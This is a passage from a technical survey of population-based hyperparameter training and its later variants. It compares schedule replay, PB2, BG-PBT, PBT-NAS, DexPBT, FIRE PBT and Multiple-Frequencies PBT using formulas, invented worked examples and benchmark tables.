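| Humanoid (reward) | 9,272 (8,831–9,737) | 6,939 (4,372–8,887) |

On the three image-classification tasks, a single new network trained with the schedule did as well as the best of the original population, so the original weights don't seem to have been essential. Weights may matter more in ordinary PBT, where workers inherit them without resets.

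On Humanoid, where an agent learns to control a simulated body, the replayed networks scored about 25 per cent lower and varied much more. The loss of inherited weights probably does not explain the drop, because replaying also lowered the score of ASHA, a method that never copies weights between runs. ASHA starts many training runs, stops the weaker ones early and gives the rest more time. When Chebykin and colleagues replayed its best settings in the same experiment, its score fell from 8,241 to 6,197, which is also about 25 per cent.

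In both methods, the original score belongs to the best of several networks, while the replay score is that of a typical new one. When results depend heavily on luck, the best network will usually have been lucky, and a new network with the same settings will usually do worse. About a quarter of the replayed Humanoid networks scored above 8,887, so the best of eight would pass that mark about 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), which would put it within the range of the original runs. This is only a rough guide to the effect of keeping the best network, because the replay scores combine schedules from eight different populations.

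A replayed schedule can also be badly timed. PBT might lower the learning rate just after a worker has learned to walk, but a new agent may learn to walk much earlier or later, so the old schedule would make the change at the wrong moment. Bad timing may explain some of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain much of ASHA's drop, because ASHA chose its settings before training began and did not adjust them to an agent's progress.

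### Two ways of seeing PBT

The experiments support two views of what PBT is for. The first is that PBT finds hyperparameter schedules, and the trained networks are almost a by-product. The image-classification replays are the best evidence for this view, and the translation runs also fit it. In the translation runs, PBT found a learning rate that started low, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then decayed, much like the schedule experts had designed by hand. It also raised the dropout rate almost tenfold, brought it back down and slowly raised it again, a pattern that Jaderberg and colleagues thought people would be unlikely to try.

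A schedule is useful in practice because it can be reused. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* describes a feature called training replay, meant for people who need to retrain a model on slightly different data without running a large population again. With eight workers, finding a schedule takes about as much compute as eight training runs. Training twenty more networks on that schedule would bring the total to 28 runs, compared with 168 if each network needed a new population.

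On the second view, PBT is a way of training weights, and its product is the best network at the end. The schedule may work only for the lineage that produced it, but that may not matter to someone who needs one good agent. Doulazmi and colleagues take this view explicitly, and their experiment with identical settings is the strongest evidence for it. Chebykin and colleagues suggest that it may be the better view where training is unstable, as in reinforcement learning, where replaying the schedule gave worse results.

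The gain can come from either source, depending on the task. Image classifiers trained with the same settings tend to reach similar accuracy, so copying the luckiest worker's weights helps little and the hyperparameter schedule matters most. Reinforcement-learning agents trained with the same settings can differ widely in performance, so copying weights from the best ones can help much more, even when the hyperparameters never change. The evidence for this division is still thin, since it comes from three fairly small image datasets and a handful of simulated-robot tasks.

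### What a fair comparison needs

Many claims about PBT depend on what it is compared with. The most common mistake is to compare the best worker in a population with a single ordinary run. Suppose the scores of independent runs are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 40 such runs will score about 122 on average, even with no improvement in training. The right comparison for the best of N PBT workers is the best of N independent runs, as in the 2017 game experiments.

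Comparing averages can also mislead, because copying alone raises the average, as in the ten-worker example. In one logic-puzzle experiment by Xu and colleagues that began from well-tuned settings, PBT led independent training by 2.2 percentage points on the population average but by only 0.1 on the best worker. The average matters if the user will keep all the networks, and the best worker's score matters if the user will keep only one.

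PBT and the baseline also need the same total computation, not just the same running time. Matching the number of training steps is not enough if PBT can change a setting such as the batch size, which affects how much computation each step takes. This total should include any earlier runs used to choose settings for either method.

Those earlier runs can change which method looks best. Chebykin and colleagues compared their method with five older PBT variants on eight tasks, using selection intervals of 1, 3.3, 10 and 33.3 per cent of the run. Their method was clearly ahead when they pooled the results for all four intervals. When they picked the best interval for each task, which took four times as much computation, the older variant BG-PBT was slightly ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant.

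Equal tuning effort also means giving the baseline a reasonable schedule. In the 2017 DeepMind Lab experiments, random search drew its hyperparameters once, while PBT could keep changing them. Some of PBT's advantage might have disappeared if the baseline had used a simple decaying learning rate. In the stricter image-generation experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues tried several decay schedules for the baseline, with 45 workers each, and kept the best. PBT still raised the Inception score, a measure of image quality, from 6.45 to 6.89. They also chose the best network by one version of the score and reported another, which reduces the risk that a lucky measurement inflated the reported result.

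A comparison also needs several independent populations. The workers in one PBT run copy from one another and may all descend from the same lucky network, so 40 workers don't give 40 independent results. Doulazmi and colleagues used seven populations per method and Chebykin and colleagues used eight, while the 2017 Atari results come from three populations. On the Atari game Gravitar, 40 workers scored 4,481 with PBT and 4,018 without it, but the reported spread of the PBT result was 540, larger than the 463-point difference.

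The comparison also depends on how long training runs. On Walker2D, Doulazmi and colleagues found that PBT scored 3,822 against random search's 3,309 after 50 million steps, but 3,870 against 7,005 after a billion.

A direct answer to the question of weights or hyperparameters would take four groups of runs on the same task, with equal numbers of workers:

| | Workers train independently | Workers copy weights |
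|---|---|---|
| Default hyperparameters | A | B |
| Schedule found by PBT | C | D |

The difference between A and B would measure the benefit of copying weights, and the difference between A and C would measure the benefit of the schedule. If D beat A by more than the sum of those two benefits, copying and scheduling would each be making the other more effective, as seems to have happened on the horseshoe level. Comparing D with a fifth group running ordinary PBT would test whether adjusting the hyperparameters to the workers' own progress helps. Doulazmi and colleagues ran A and B. Chebykin and colleagues replayed schedules on single networks, which is close to C, but they used a different version of PBT and different training settings, so their scores cannot fill in the rest of the table.

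## How have later versions changed who is replaced and how new settings are chosen?

The 2017 algorithm changes hyperparameters without using the population's earlier results to judge which values work. This works well enough with 40 or 80 workers but can fail with ten, as in the 2017 Atari runs. Later versions fit a statistical model to earlier results to choose new settings, search over the shape of the network as well, or give new settings to workers that have not copied anyone.

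### Choosing settings from past gains

*Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) introduced PB2, which treats choosing hyperparameters as a bandit problem, meaning a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. PB2 uses the same truncation selection as PBT, so a weak worker still copies the weights of a strong one. But PB2 picks new hyperparameters for the weak worker from anywhere in the allowed range, based on every setting the population has tried so far, instead of copying the strong worker's.

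After each selection interval, the program records each worker's setting x, the time t, and the gain y in its fitness since the last comparison. A worker that inherited excellent weights has high fitness whatever its learning rate, so the gain is a fairer measure of the setting than fitness itself. A network's final fitness is its starting fitness plus all its gains, so one that starts at 10 and gains 5, 3 and 1 ends at 19. Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore search for the best final network by seeking the largest gain in each interval.

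A Gaussian process then predicts the gain from settings nobody has tried. This is a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results, and it attaches an uncertainty to every prediction. For a candidate setting x, the predicted gain μ and the uncertainty s are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

s²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

Here y is the list of past gains, K is a table of the similarities between the tried settings, k(x) lists their similarities to x, k(x,x) is the similarity of x to itself, σ² is the noise in the measured gains and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty is small near settings that workers have used and large far from them.

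The best learning rate changes as training goes on, so old results should count for less. The model assumes that the gain function drifts:

f₍ₜ₊₁₎(x) = √(1−ω) fₜ(x) + √ω g₍ₜ₊₁₎(x)

where g is a new random function at each interval and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of the drift. Two observations d intervals apart then have their similarity multiplied by (1−ω)^(d/2). With ω = 0.2, a result from ten intervals ago keeps about a third of its similarity to a new one. The program estimates ω from the data.

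The program chooses the setting x that maximises μ(x) + √β s(x), where μ(x) is the predicted gain, s(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and β controls how much weight the uncertainty gets. Suppose √β is 1.5, a low learning rate has a predicted gain of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and a high one has a predicted gain of 8 with an uncertainty of 3. The low rate scores 11.5 and the high rate scores 12.5, so the next copy trains at the high rate despite its smaller predicted gain.

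If two workers need settings at once, the program does not have to wait for the first result. The formula for s² uses the settings tried but not their gains, so the uncertainty falls as soon as a worker receives a setting. In this invented example, if the uncertainty at the high rate falls from 3 to 1, that rate is worth 9.5 and the second copy gets the low one.

### What the guarantee covers

Parker-Holder and colleagues also proved a bound on PB2's regret. In each interval, the regret is the gap between the largest gain that any setting could have given and the largest that any worker achieved. With high probability, the total over T intervals with B workers is at most

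√(C₁Tβ_T (T/(ÑB) + 1)(γ + (ÑB)³ω)) + 2

C₁ is a constant that depends on the noise, and β_T is the value of β at the end of the run. Ñ is the length of the blocks into which the proof divides the run, and γ measures how much ÑB observations can reveal about the gain function. As ω approaches zero, Ñ can approach T, and the total regret then grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per interval tends to zero. If the gains in successive intervals are unrelated, the bound grows in proportion to T and the average regret need not fall.

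The formula guarantees little between these extremes, because for any fixed ω above zero the bound grows at least in proportion to T, whichever block length the proof uses. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the best setting hardly changes during the run, which is also when a schedule is least useful.

The bound also treats each interval separately. In the model, the gain depends on the setting and the time but not on the weights, so a setting that lowers fitness now but allows larger gains later counts as a bad choice. PB2 can therefore search more efficiently than PBT and still be greedy. Doulazmi and colleagues found this pattern on simulated-robot tasks, where PB2 matched or beat PBT in most environments but fell behind random search in long runs.

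### Results with four and eight workers

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested PB2 on four control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each worker trained for a million steps, and PB2 compared the workers every 50,000 steps, so a population of four produced only about 80 observations for the model. Each score below is the median of the best worker's score across ten runs. ASHA, which stops weak runs early, had the same total budget.

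| Task | Workers | Random search | ASHA | PBT | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 234 | 236 | 223 | 276 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 161 | 213 | 159 | 235 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,638 | 1,819 | 1,492 | 2,346 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 8,094 | 7,899 | 8,893 | 8,179 |
| BipedalWalker | 8 | 240 | 255 | 277 | 291 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 175 | 231 | 247 | 275 |

With four workers, PBT did worse than random search on three of the four tasks, and PB2 beat both on those three. With eight workers, PB2's lead over PBT fell from 24 to 5 per cent on BipedalWalker and from 48 to 11 per cent on LunarLander. With 16, both methods scored above 300 on BipedalWalker, though PB2 reached that score sooner. PB2's model of past results seems to matter most when there are too few workers to cover the range of settings by chance.

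PB2 also helps when the researcher has chosen a poor range. In another BipedalWalker test, the batch size could be anywhere from 5,000 to 200,000, and a worker at the top of that range used a fifth of its training data on a single gradient step. PB2 reached a median of 203, while PBT ended at −12. PB2 can leave a bad region in one round, which takes PBT many rounds of small perturbations.

### Settings that are not numbers

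Some hyperparameters are choices from a list, such as whether to flip, crop or change the colours of the training images in an image-based game. The 2020 version of PB2 picked among such options at random. It also left the choice out of its Gaussian process, which therefore could not distinguish between two workers with the same learning rate but different image alterations.

*Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues, 2021) gives each option a weight that rises when the workers using it improve. The program draws several different options at once, with probabilities that depend on these weights, and rescales the weights so that an option that does well early cannot dominate permanently. The regret bound for this part of the method allows abrupt changes in the rewards, but the number of changes must be much smaller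 than √T, where T is the number of rounds. The experiments had about 50 rounds, so the number of changes would have to be much smaller than roughly 7.

After drawing an option, the program chooses the numerical settings in one of two ways. PB2-Mult fits a separate Gaussian process for each option. This suits cases where the best learning rate depends heavily on the option, but it splits the data. Four workers over 50 rounds give about 200 observations, or 25 for each of eight options. PB2-Mix fits a single model whose measure of similarity is

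(1−λ)(kₓ + kₕ) + λkₓkₕ

where kₓ compares the numerical settings and kₕ compares the options. The sum lets a result under one option inform predictions for the others. The product lets the effect of a learning rate differ from option to option, and the program fits λ to find the right balance.

The main test used seven games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, so that agents can face levels they have never seen. With four workers, PBT averaged 85.6 per cent of the score of the 2020 version of PB2, PB2-Mult averaged 105.3 per cent and PB2-Mix 112.1 per cent. The gain for PB2-Mix was only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.044, over 35 results from five runs of each game), and PB2-Mix did not score highest in every game.

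The record of choices is stronger evidence about the mechanism. Early in training on the game BigFish, the program often chose to cover parts of the image with coloured patches. It had dropped this alteration by the end, when it no longer improved scores. Parker-Holder and colleagues also point out that all these versions selected workers by their scores on training levels, so the program may have deleted the workers that would have done best on new levels.

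### Why different architectures cannot share weights

A network's architecture is its layout, including how many layers it has and how wide they are. PBT can change a learning rate and keep training the same weights, but changing the architecture changes which weights exist. A layer that connects 64 units to 32 has 2,048 connection weights, while one that connects 64 to 128 has 8,192, so copying the smaller layer into the larger would leave three quarters of the connections without a value. Even when the sizes match, the copied layer was trained on inputs in the form its old neighbouring layers produced.

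*Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gets round this by transferring behaviour. Its method, BG-PBT, divides a run into generations. Within a generation it works much like PB2, except that a weak worker copies a strong one's architecture as well as its weights. By the end of a generation, one or two architectures usually dominate.

When scores stop improving, the program creates a new population with new architectures. The first generation's architectures are random, and later ones come from random search or from a model of how well earlier architectures did. Each new network then learns from one of the best old ones by distillation, which means training a network to reproduce another's outputs. It minimises

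α_RL·L_RL + α_V‖V_old − V_new‖ + α_π·KL(π_old ‖ π_new)

averaged over situations that the new network meets. L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. V is a network's estimate of future reward, π gives the probabilities of its actions, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The α values set the balance. The program gradually reduces the two imitation terms to zero, so by the end of the generation the new network is learning only from reward.

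BG-PBT searches over 15 settings, six of which describe the architecture. With so many settings, a Gaussian process has too little data to predict well everywhere, so the program searches only a trust region, the area around the best current setting. The region grows after several suggestions in a row put workers among the top performers, and shrinks after several failures. If it becomes too small, the program restarts the Gaussian process.

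Wan and colleagues tested the method with eight workers on seven simulated-robot tasks. The scores below are averages over seven runs, and higher is better. The random-search column shows the better of two versions, one that searched over architectures and one that did not.

| Task | Random search | PBT | PB2 | BG-PBT, fixed architecture | BG-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,780 | 8,955 | 8,954 | 9,352 | 10,349 |
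| HalfCheetah | 10,340 | 8,455 | 8,629 | 9,483 | 13,450 |
| Humanoid | 4,652 | 7,954 | 8,452 | 10,359 | 9,171 |
| Hopper | 943 | 2,002 | 2,027 | 2,511 | 2,569 |
| Reacher | −24.2 | −32.9 | −26.6 | −17.6 | −19.2 |
| Fetch | 8.6 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| UR5e | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 10.7 |

BG-PBT beat PBT and PB2 on all seven tasks. PB2's advantage over PBT was much weaker than in the 2020 experiments. PB2 was ahead on six tasks, but always by less than twice the standard error of the difference. Random search beat both PBT and PB2 on four tasks, which Wan and colleagues attribute to overly greedy copying early in the run.

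Searching over architectures helped most on HalfCheetah and Fetch and lowered the average on Humanoid and Reacher. The fixed-architecture version also leaves out distillation, so the gain on HalfCheetah could have come from better architectures or from starting again with fresh networks. On Ant, the program moved towards wider networks late in training. Large networks can be unstable when trained from scratch, and distillation offers a way to reach them gradually.

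A drawback of distillation is that it uses extra experience from the environment, although BG-PBT still beat the earlier methods when Wan and colleagues roughly halved its training budget. Their regret bound does not cover the transfer between architectures. BG-PBT also sometimes picked poor architectures, which selection then removed.

### Building a network from two parents

Chebykin, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2023) at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, overcame the same obstacle without distillation. Their method, PBT-NAS, described in *Shrink-Perturb Improves Architecture Mixing during Population Based Training for Neural Architecture Search*, replaces each network in the bottom 25 per cent with a mixture of two from the top 25 per cent. It copies the better parent, then gives each layer a 25 per cent chance of being replaced by the layer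 in the same position in the other parent. A network with 12 layers would take about three from the weaker parent.

Every layer therefore already has trained weights of the right shape. To help a copied layer adapt to the layers around it, the program applies shrink-perturb, which multiplies the weights by a constant below one and adds random noise. Chebykin and colleagues describe this as a compromise between copying the weights exactly and starting from random ones. The new network may do badly at first, but it trains for several epochs (passes through the data) before the next comparison.

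Different architectures train at different speeds, so PBT-NAS waits until all the networks have finished the same number of epochs before selecting among them. Otherwise selection would favour small, fast networks. The layers in each position must be interchangeable, which limits the architectures PBT-NAS can explore. Because it only recombines existing layers, a type of layer that disappears from a position throughout the population cannot return to that position.

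On image generation and on controlling simulated robots from images, PBT-NAS did better than random search and a version of PBT that mutates architectures, though each experiment had only three runs. The method also changes ancestry in PBT, since a network with two parents can have layers that trace back to different initial networks.

Shrink-perturb has since proved useful when the architecture stays the same. Iterated PBT, a 2026 method by Chebykin and colleagues, restarts a stalled population by multiplying the old weights by 0.2 and adding a new random initialisation multiplied by 0.1. It also gives half the workers entirely random weights. Either copying the old weights unchanged or discarding them all gave much worse results. On Humanoid and Hopper, replacing shrink-perturb with BG-PBT's distillation barely changed the scores, although distillation needs a procedure designed for the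 task.

### Changing settings without copying weights

In standard PBT, a middling worker may never copy another worker and can keep its original hyperparameters for the whole run. Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) changed this in *DexPBT*, where they trained simulated robot hands. They divide workers into three groups by rank. The top 30 per cent continue unchanged. The bottom 30 per cent copy the weights and hyperparameters of top workers, and the copied hyperparameters then mutate. The middle 40 per cent keep their own weights, but their hyperparameters also mutate.

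Each ordinary numerical hyperparameter has a 20 per cent chance of changing at each mutation. If it changes, the program either multiplies or divides it, with equal probability, by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5. Upward and downward changes therefore balance out over many rounds, unlike with PBT's usual factors of 0.8 and 1.2.

A new setting can lower a worker's score at first but help it later, so the program exempts a worker from PBT updates for 50 million steps after a mutation. The normal selection interval is 20 million steps. Selection starts only after 200 million steps, so that copies of one lucky worker do not fill the population early.

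Like the 2017 algorithm, DexPBT has no central coordinator, and each worker computes its own rank from the shared checkpoints and scores. On a busy computing cluster, some workers may start hours after others, and comparing everyone's latest score would put the late starters at a disadvantage. DexPBT therefore compares a late starter with the checkpoints other workers saved when they had the same amount of experience. Workers with equal experience may still have used different amounts of computation, because the number of times a worker trains on each batch of data is one of the hyperparameters.

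The robot, an arm with a four-fingered hand and 23 joints in all, had three tasks: holding an object at a given point, throwing it into a container, and moving it to a series of positions and orientations. In two further tasks, a single network controlled two arms with a total of 46 joints and had to pass the object between the hands.

For the holding and orientation tasks, the required accuracy began at 7.5 centimetres and tightened by 10 per cent whenever a worker averaged more than three successes in a row, until it reached 1 centimetre. A worker on an easy target could therefore have more successes than a better one on a hard target. Petrenko and colleagues handled this in the fitness function. With ε for the current tolerance in centimetres and N for the number of consecutive successes, fitness was

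(7.5 − ε)/6.5 + 0.01N while ε was above 1, and 1 + N once it reached 1.

A worker with 20 successes at 4 centimetres scores 0.74 under this rule, and one with two successes at 1 centimetre scores 3. Gradient descent used a different, more detailed reward that gave points for reaching towards the object, lifting it and moving it closer to the target. PBT adjusted the sizes of these rewards, among other hyperparameters.

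Petrenko and colleagues compared the best of eight PBT workers with the best of eight independent runs, using equal computation. PBT did better on all five tasks, and on three only PBT reached a useful level of performance. In the one-armed orientation task, none of the eight independent runs reached the 1-centimetre tolerance. In the two-armed version, the best PBT worker achieved almost 40 successes out of a possible 50.

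Larger populations of 16 and 32 workers learned the one-armed orientation task faster and finished with better scores, and the best worker passed 42 successes. For some rotations, the best worker in the population of 32 put the object down, turned it on the table and picked it up again, which was slower but reduced the risk of dropping it. The published training curves show the spread among workers in a population, not across repeated populations, so it is hard to judge how much luck contributed. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of mutating middle-ranked workers from the effects of the other changes. All the results come from simulation, and Petrenko and colleagues warn that the forceful movements their agents learned could damage a real robot.

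### Where these versions stand

Tests in 2025 and 2026 did not show steady improvement from one variant to the next. A 2025 comparison by the CWI group found that no variant consistently beat the others. In the group's 2026 tests, with eight workers and fixed architectures, BG-PBT had the highest overall score among the older variants, whether or not the group chose the best selection interval for each task. FIRE PBT, which splits the workers into subpopulations to reduce greediness, came last, probably because eight workers are too few to split.

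Iterated PBT beat every older variant tested except BG-PBT by a statistically significant margin, even when the older variants used their best intervals. The evidence for its advantage was weakest against the original PBT, with a corrected p-value of 0.041, compared with 0.024 for PB2-Mix and 0.0009 for PB2. These p-values compare each variant only with Iterated PBT, so they do not rank the older variants against each other, but they provide no evidence that PB2's model improved on random perturbation. The advantage PB2 showed in 2020 may be specific to very small populations and short runs. BG-PBT has fared better, although these tests did not include its architecture search, and neither PBT-NAS nor DexPBT was tested.

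| Method | What a replaced worker inherits | What changes | Who is replaced | Workers compared at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBT (2017) | Weights and hyperparameters | Copied hyperparameters, at random | Bottom 20%, under truncation | Latest stored scores, or equal steps if synchronous |
| PB2 | Weights | Numerical settings by model, categories at random | Bottom fraction | Equal training steps |
| PB2-Mult, PB2-Mix | Weights | Categories by bandit, numerical settings by model | Bottom fraction | Equal training steps |
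| BG-PBT | Weights and architecture; behaviour only, between generations | Hyperparameters by model; architectures at each new generation | Bottom fraction; everyone at a new generation | Equal training steps, apart from distillation |
| PBT-NAS | Layers and their weights, from two parents | The mix of layers, with noise added to borrowed weights | Bottom 25% | Equal epochs |
| DexPBT | Weights and hyperparameters | Hyperparameters of copies and of the middle 40%, at random | Bottom 30% | Equal environment steps, using old checkpoints |

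## Why does selection favour workers that improve quickly?

PBT ranks its workers while they are still training, so it can compare only their scores so far. It therefore favours a worker that scores well now over one that would score better later, which is known as greediness. PB2 and BG-PBT are also greedy.

### How a low learning rate wins too early

An invented example with only two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. The training loss is

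L = ½(x² + 0.01y²)

which is steep in x and almost flat in y. Gradient descent usually estimates slopes from a small batch of examples, so the estimates are noisy. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and affects only x. One training step is then

x ← x − η(x + ξ)

y ← y − 0.01ηy

where η is the learning rate and ξ is the noise.

The noise keeps x from settling at zero. Each step multiplies the variance of x by (1 − η)² and adds η², where η is the learning rate, so the variance levels off at η/(2 − η). That is 0.333 at a learning rate of 0.5 and 0.026 at 0.05. The low rate is therefore much better for x but much worse for y, which shrinks by 0.05 per cent per step at the low rate and 0.5 per cent at the high one.

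Two workers start at y = 5, with x already at its noise level for the high rate. One keeps the high rate of 0.5 and the other drops to 0.05. The table gives their average losses, along with those of a third worker that switches rates near the end.

| Training | Loss from x | Loss from y | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.292 |
| 20 steps at 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.123 | 0.155 |
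| 20 steps at 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 0.269 |
| 400 steps at 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.097 |
| 400 steps at 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.002 | 0.169 |
| 380 steps at 0.5, then 20 at 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.035 |

If PBT compares the first two workers after 20 steps, it selects the low-rate worker, whose loss is 0.155, over the high-rate worker, whose loss is 0.269. The high-rate worker then copies the other's weights, overwriting its better value of y. But over 400 steps, the best of these schedules stays at the high rate for 380 steps and ends with about a third of the low-rate worker's loss.

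Waiting longer before comparing the two workers would not change their ranking. At a constant rate of 0.5, the high-rate worker's loss never falls below 0.167, and the low-rate worker is ahead from the first step onwards. The high-rate worker's progress on y shows in the ranking only after its rate comes down.

Selection also keeps lowering the learning rate. Suppose after 100 steps at 0.05, the explore step produces one copy at 0.04 and another at 0.06. Twenty steps later their losses are 0.122 and 0.126, so selection favours the lower rate again. Raising the learning rate gives a higher loss at first and a lower one later, while cutting it does the reverse.

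Wu and colleagues studied this effect in 2018 and called it short-horizon bias. A program that tunes the learning rate based on only the next few steps will set it too low for the whole run. In 2019, DeepMind and the self-driving-car company Waymo described the same weakness in PBT, which tended to discard networks that improved slowly at first before they could catch up.

In reinforcement learning, Doulazmi and colleagues call the result hyperparameter collapse. It affects both the learning rate and the entropy cost, a setting that encourages an agent to vary its actions. Lowering either often raises the score quickly but leaves the agent less able to find better behaviour. They distinguish this collapse from the loss of diversity they saw when workers copied only weights.

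### Comparing rates of improvement

PBT lowered the learning rate too early in a much larger experiment on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs. A well-known hand-tuned schedule raises the rate during the first five epochs, holds it steady, and divides it by ten at epochs 30, 60 and 80. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* reports that PBT reduced the rate from the start of the run, and that its final accuracy was about five percentage points lower than with the hand-tuned schedule.

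FIRE PBT, the method this paper introduced, judges some workers by how fast their weights can improve. It divides the workers into a group of evaluators and sub-populations arranged in levels. The bottom sub-population runs ordinary PBT and selects workers by their current accuracy. Each sub-population above it also runs PBT, but its members' fitness depends on how quickly their weights improve when trained with the hyperparameters of the level below.

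An evaluator measures this in four steps:

1. It copies the weights of a worker in an upper sub-population and the hyperparameters of the fittest worker one level down.
2. It trains with this combination and regularly records its accuracy.
3. The program compares the resulting curve with those of other evaluators. Since the curves may start at different heights, it finds where the lower one first reaches the starting level of the higher one.
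4. From there, it compares the best accuracy that each curve reaches over the same number of steps. The sum of these differences is the fitness of the worker whose weights the evaluator copied.

In the invented example, the high-rate worker has a loss of 0.213 after 100 steps, and the low-rate worker has a loss of 0.126. An evaluator takes the high-rate worker's weights and trains them at a rate of 0.05. Its loss reaches 0.126 within eight steps and 0.078 after another 12. Over 12 steps from the same loss, the low-rate worker only reaches 0.125. Ordinary selection would have discarded the high-rate worker, but FIRE PBT would give it the higher fitness.

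Evaluators also pass weights down to the next level. An evaluator keeps training as long as it seems likely to overtake the worker whose hyperparameters it borrowed. To succeed, it needs a higher best score over the stretch where the curves overlap, and it must lead at enough points to pass a binomial test at the 1 per cent level (11 out of 12, for example). The lower worker then copies the evaluator's weights and keeps its own hyperparameters. The test is probably less strict than it looks, because successive scores from the same network are not independent.

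If this works, the final network has trained under the hyperparameters of each level in turn, from the top down. On ImageNet, the learning rate then stays high for longer before it falls. The method assumes that if two networks perform equally well under similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. Doulazmi and colleagues consider this quite a strong assumption. A network could, for instance, be improving fast towards a poor solution.

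The table below gives the ImageNet results in per cent. The program chose the network with the highest accuracy on 10,000 images held out of the training set, and the last column gives that network's accuracy on separate test images.

| Method | Workers | Best validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search around the hand-tuned schedule | 50 | 80.5 | 76.0 |
| PBT | 50 | 75.8 | 70.9 |
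| FIRE PBT, two sub-populations | 22 | 80.1 | 76.2 |
| FIRE PBT, three sub-populations | 36 | 80.4 | 76.4 |
| FIRE PBT, four sub-populations | 50 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The random search varied only the overall scale of a schedule that experts had already worked out. This gave it a big advantage, so PBT's deficit doesn't show that random search is generally better at finding schedules. FIRE PBT matched the expert schedule without being given it, and its schedules worked about as well when replayed on new networks. Increasing the number of workers from 22 to 50 made no clear difference to test accuracy.

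FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher scores than PBT and random search on two reinforcement learning tasks with simulated bodies, Ant and Humanoid. The tests used 50 workers training for 6 billion steps, with only three runs of each method.

### Comparing workers at several intervals

A longer selection interval makes selection less greedy, because workers have more steps to improve before they are compared. In the invented example, if workers can have any constant learning rate, the best one is about 0.08 for a 20-step comparison and about 0.15 for a 400-step comparison. But 400 steps at 0.15 still end with a loss of 0.078, more than twice the loss from the late switch, and longer intervals leave fewer opportunities to switch.

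Multiple-Frequencies PBT, which Doulazmi and colleagues published in June 2025, uses several selection intervals at once. Its 32 agents form four sub-populations of eight, which undergo selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps respectively. Within each sub-population, the top half continues unchanged, and the bottom quarter copies the top quarter as usual.

The third quarter is open to migration. If an agent there scores lower than an agent from another sub-population, it copies that agent's weights. What happens to the hyperparameters depends on where the weights came from:

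- If the better agent comes from a slower sub-population, the program copies its hyperparameters too. Its lead suggests that the faster sub-population has been too greedy.
- If it comes from a faster sub-population, the program copies only the weights and combines them with the hyperparameters of the best agent in the slower group. The slower group can use what the other agent has learned without taking on a learning rate that may have fallen too far.

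Doulazmi and colleagues compared the method with PBT and random search on five simulated-robot tasks, using 32 agents for each. PBT performed selection every million steps. Scores are interquartile means over seven runs.

| Task | Random search, 50M steps | PBT, 50M | Random search, 1B steps | PBT, 1B | Multiple-Frequencies PBT, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
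| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search on three tasks and close behind on Ant. After a billion steps, PBT was behind on every task except Hopper, where the two were nearly level. Since random search is in effect PBT with an infinitely long selection interval, selection must have caused the shortfall.

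Multiple-Frequencies PBT had the highest score on all five tasks at both lengths. After a billion steps it led random search by about 35 per cent on Humanoid and Walker2D, but by only 6 or 7 per cent on Ant and HalfCheetah.

One PBT run on Humanoid stopped improving after 340 million of its 3 billion steps. Humanoid has many behaviours, such as running on one leg, that score fairly well but are hard to improve on gradually. An agent that has learned one of these has to score worse for a while to find something better, and frequent selection removes it during that time.

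In Multiple-Frequencies PBT's schedule for the same task, the learning rate briefly rose and fell under fast selection, declined slowly in the slower sub-populations, then dropped quickly under fast selection again. This fits the invented example, where a sharp cut is right for the last 20 steps but wrong for the first 20.

Doulazmi and colleagues also ran ordinary PBT with each of the four intervals. Most of the slower versions beat random search, so selection can help in long runs if it happens less often. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, which a researcher would not know in advance. Multiple-Frequencies PBT roughly matched or beat the best single interval. Part of its performance came from the one-sided migration rule, because results were worse when hyperparameters always moved with the weights and when the sub-populations did not exchange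 anything.

Simpler remedies gave mixed results. With 80 agents instead of 32, PBT improved greatly on Hopper but still did poorly on Walker2D. On Humanoid, it did worse with 64 agents than with 32. Bringing back the best agents from earlier in the run helped on Hopper, where PBT's scores sometimes collapsed, but on Humanoid the saved agents soon all behaved in the same mediocre way.

### Restarting with a longer interval

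Splitting a population requires many workers. Iterated PBT, which Chebykin and colleagues first released in November 2025, instead keeps one population of eight workers. Its selection interval starts at 1 per cent of the training budget. When progress stalls, the program partly resets the weights, chooses new hyperparameters and doubles the interval.

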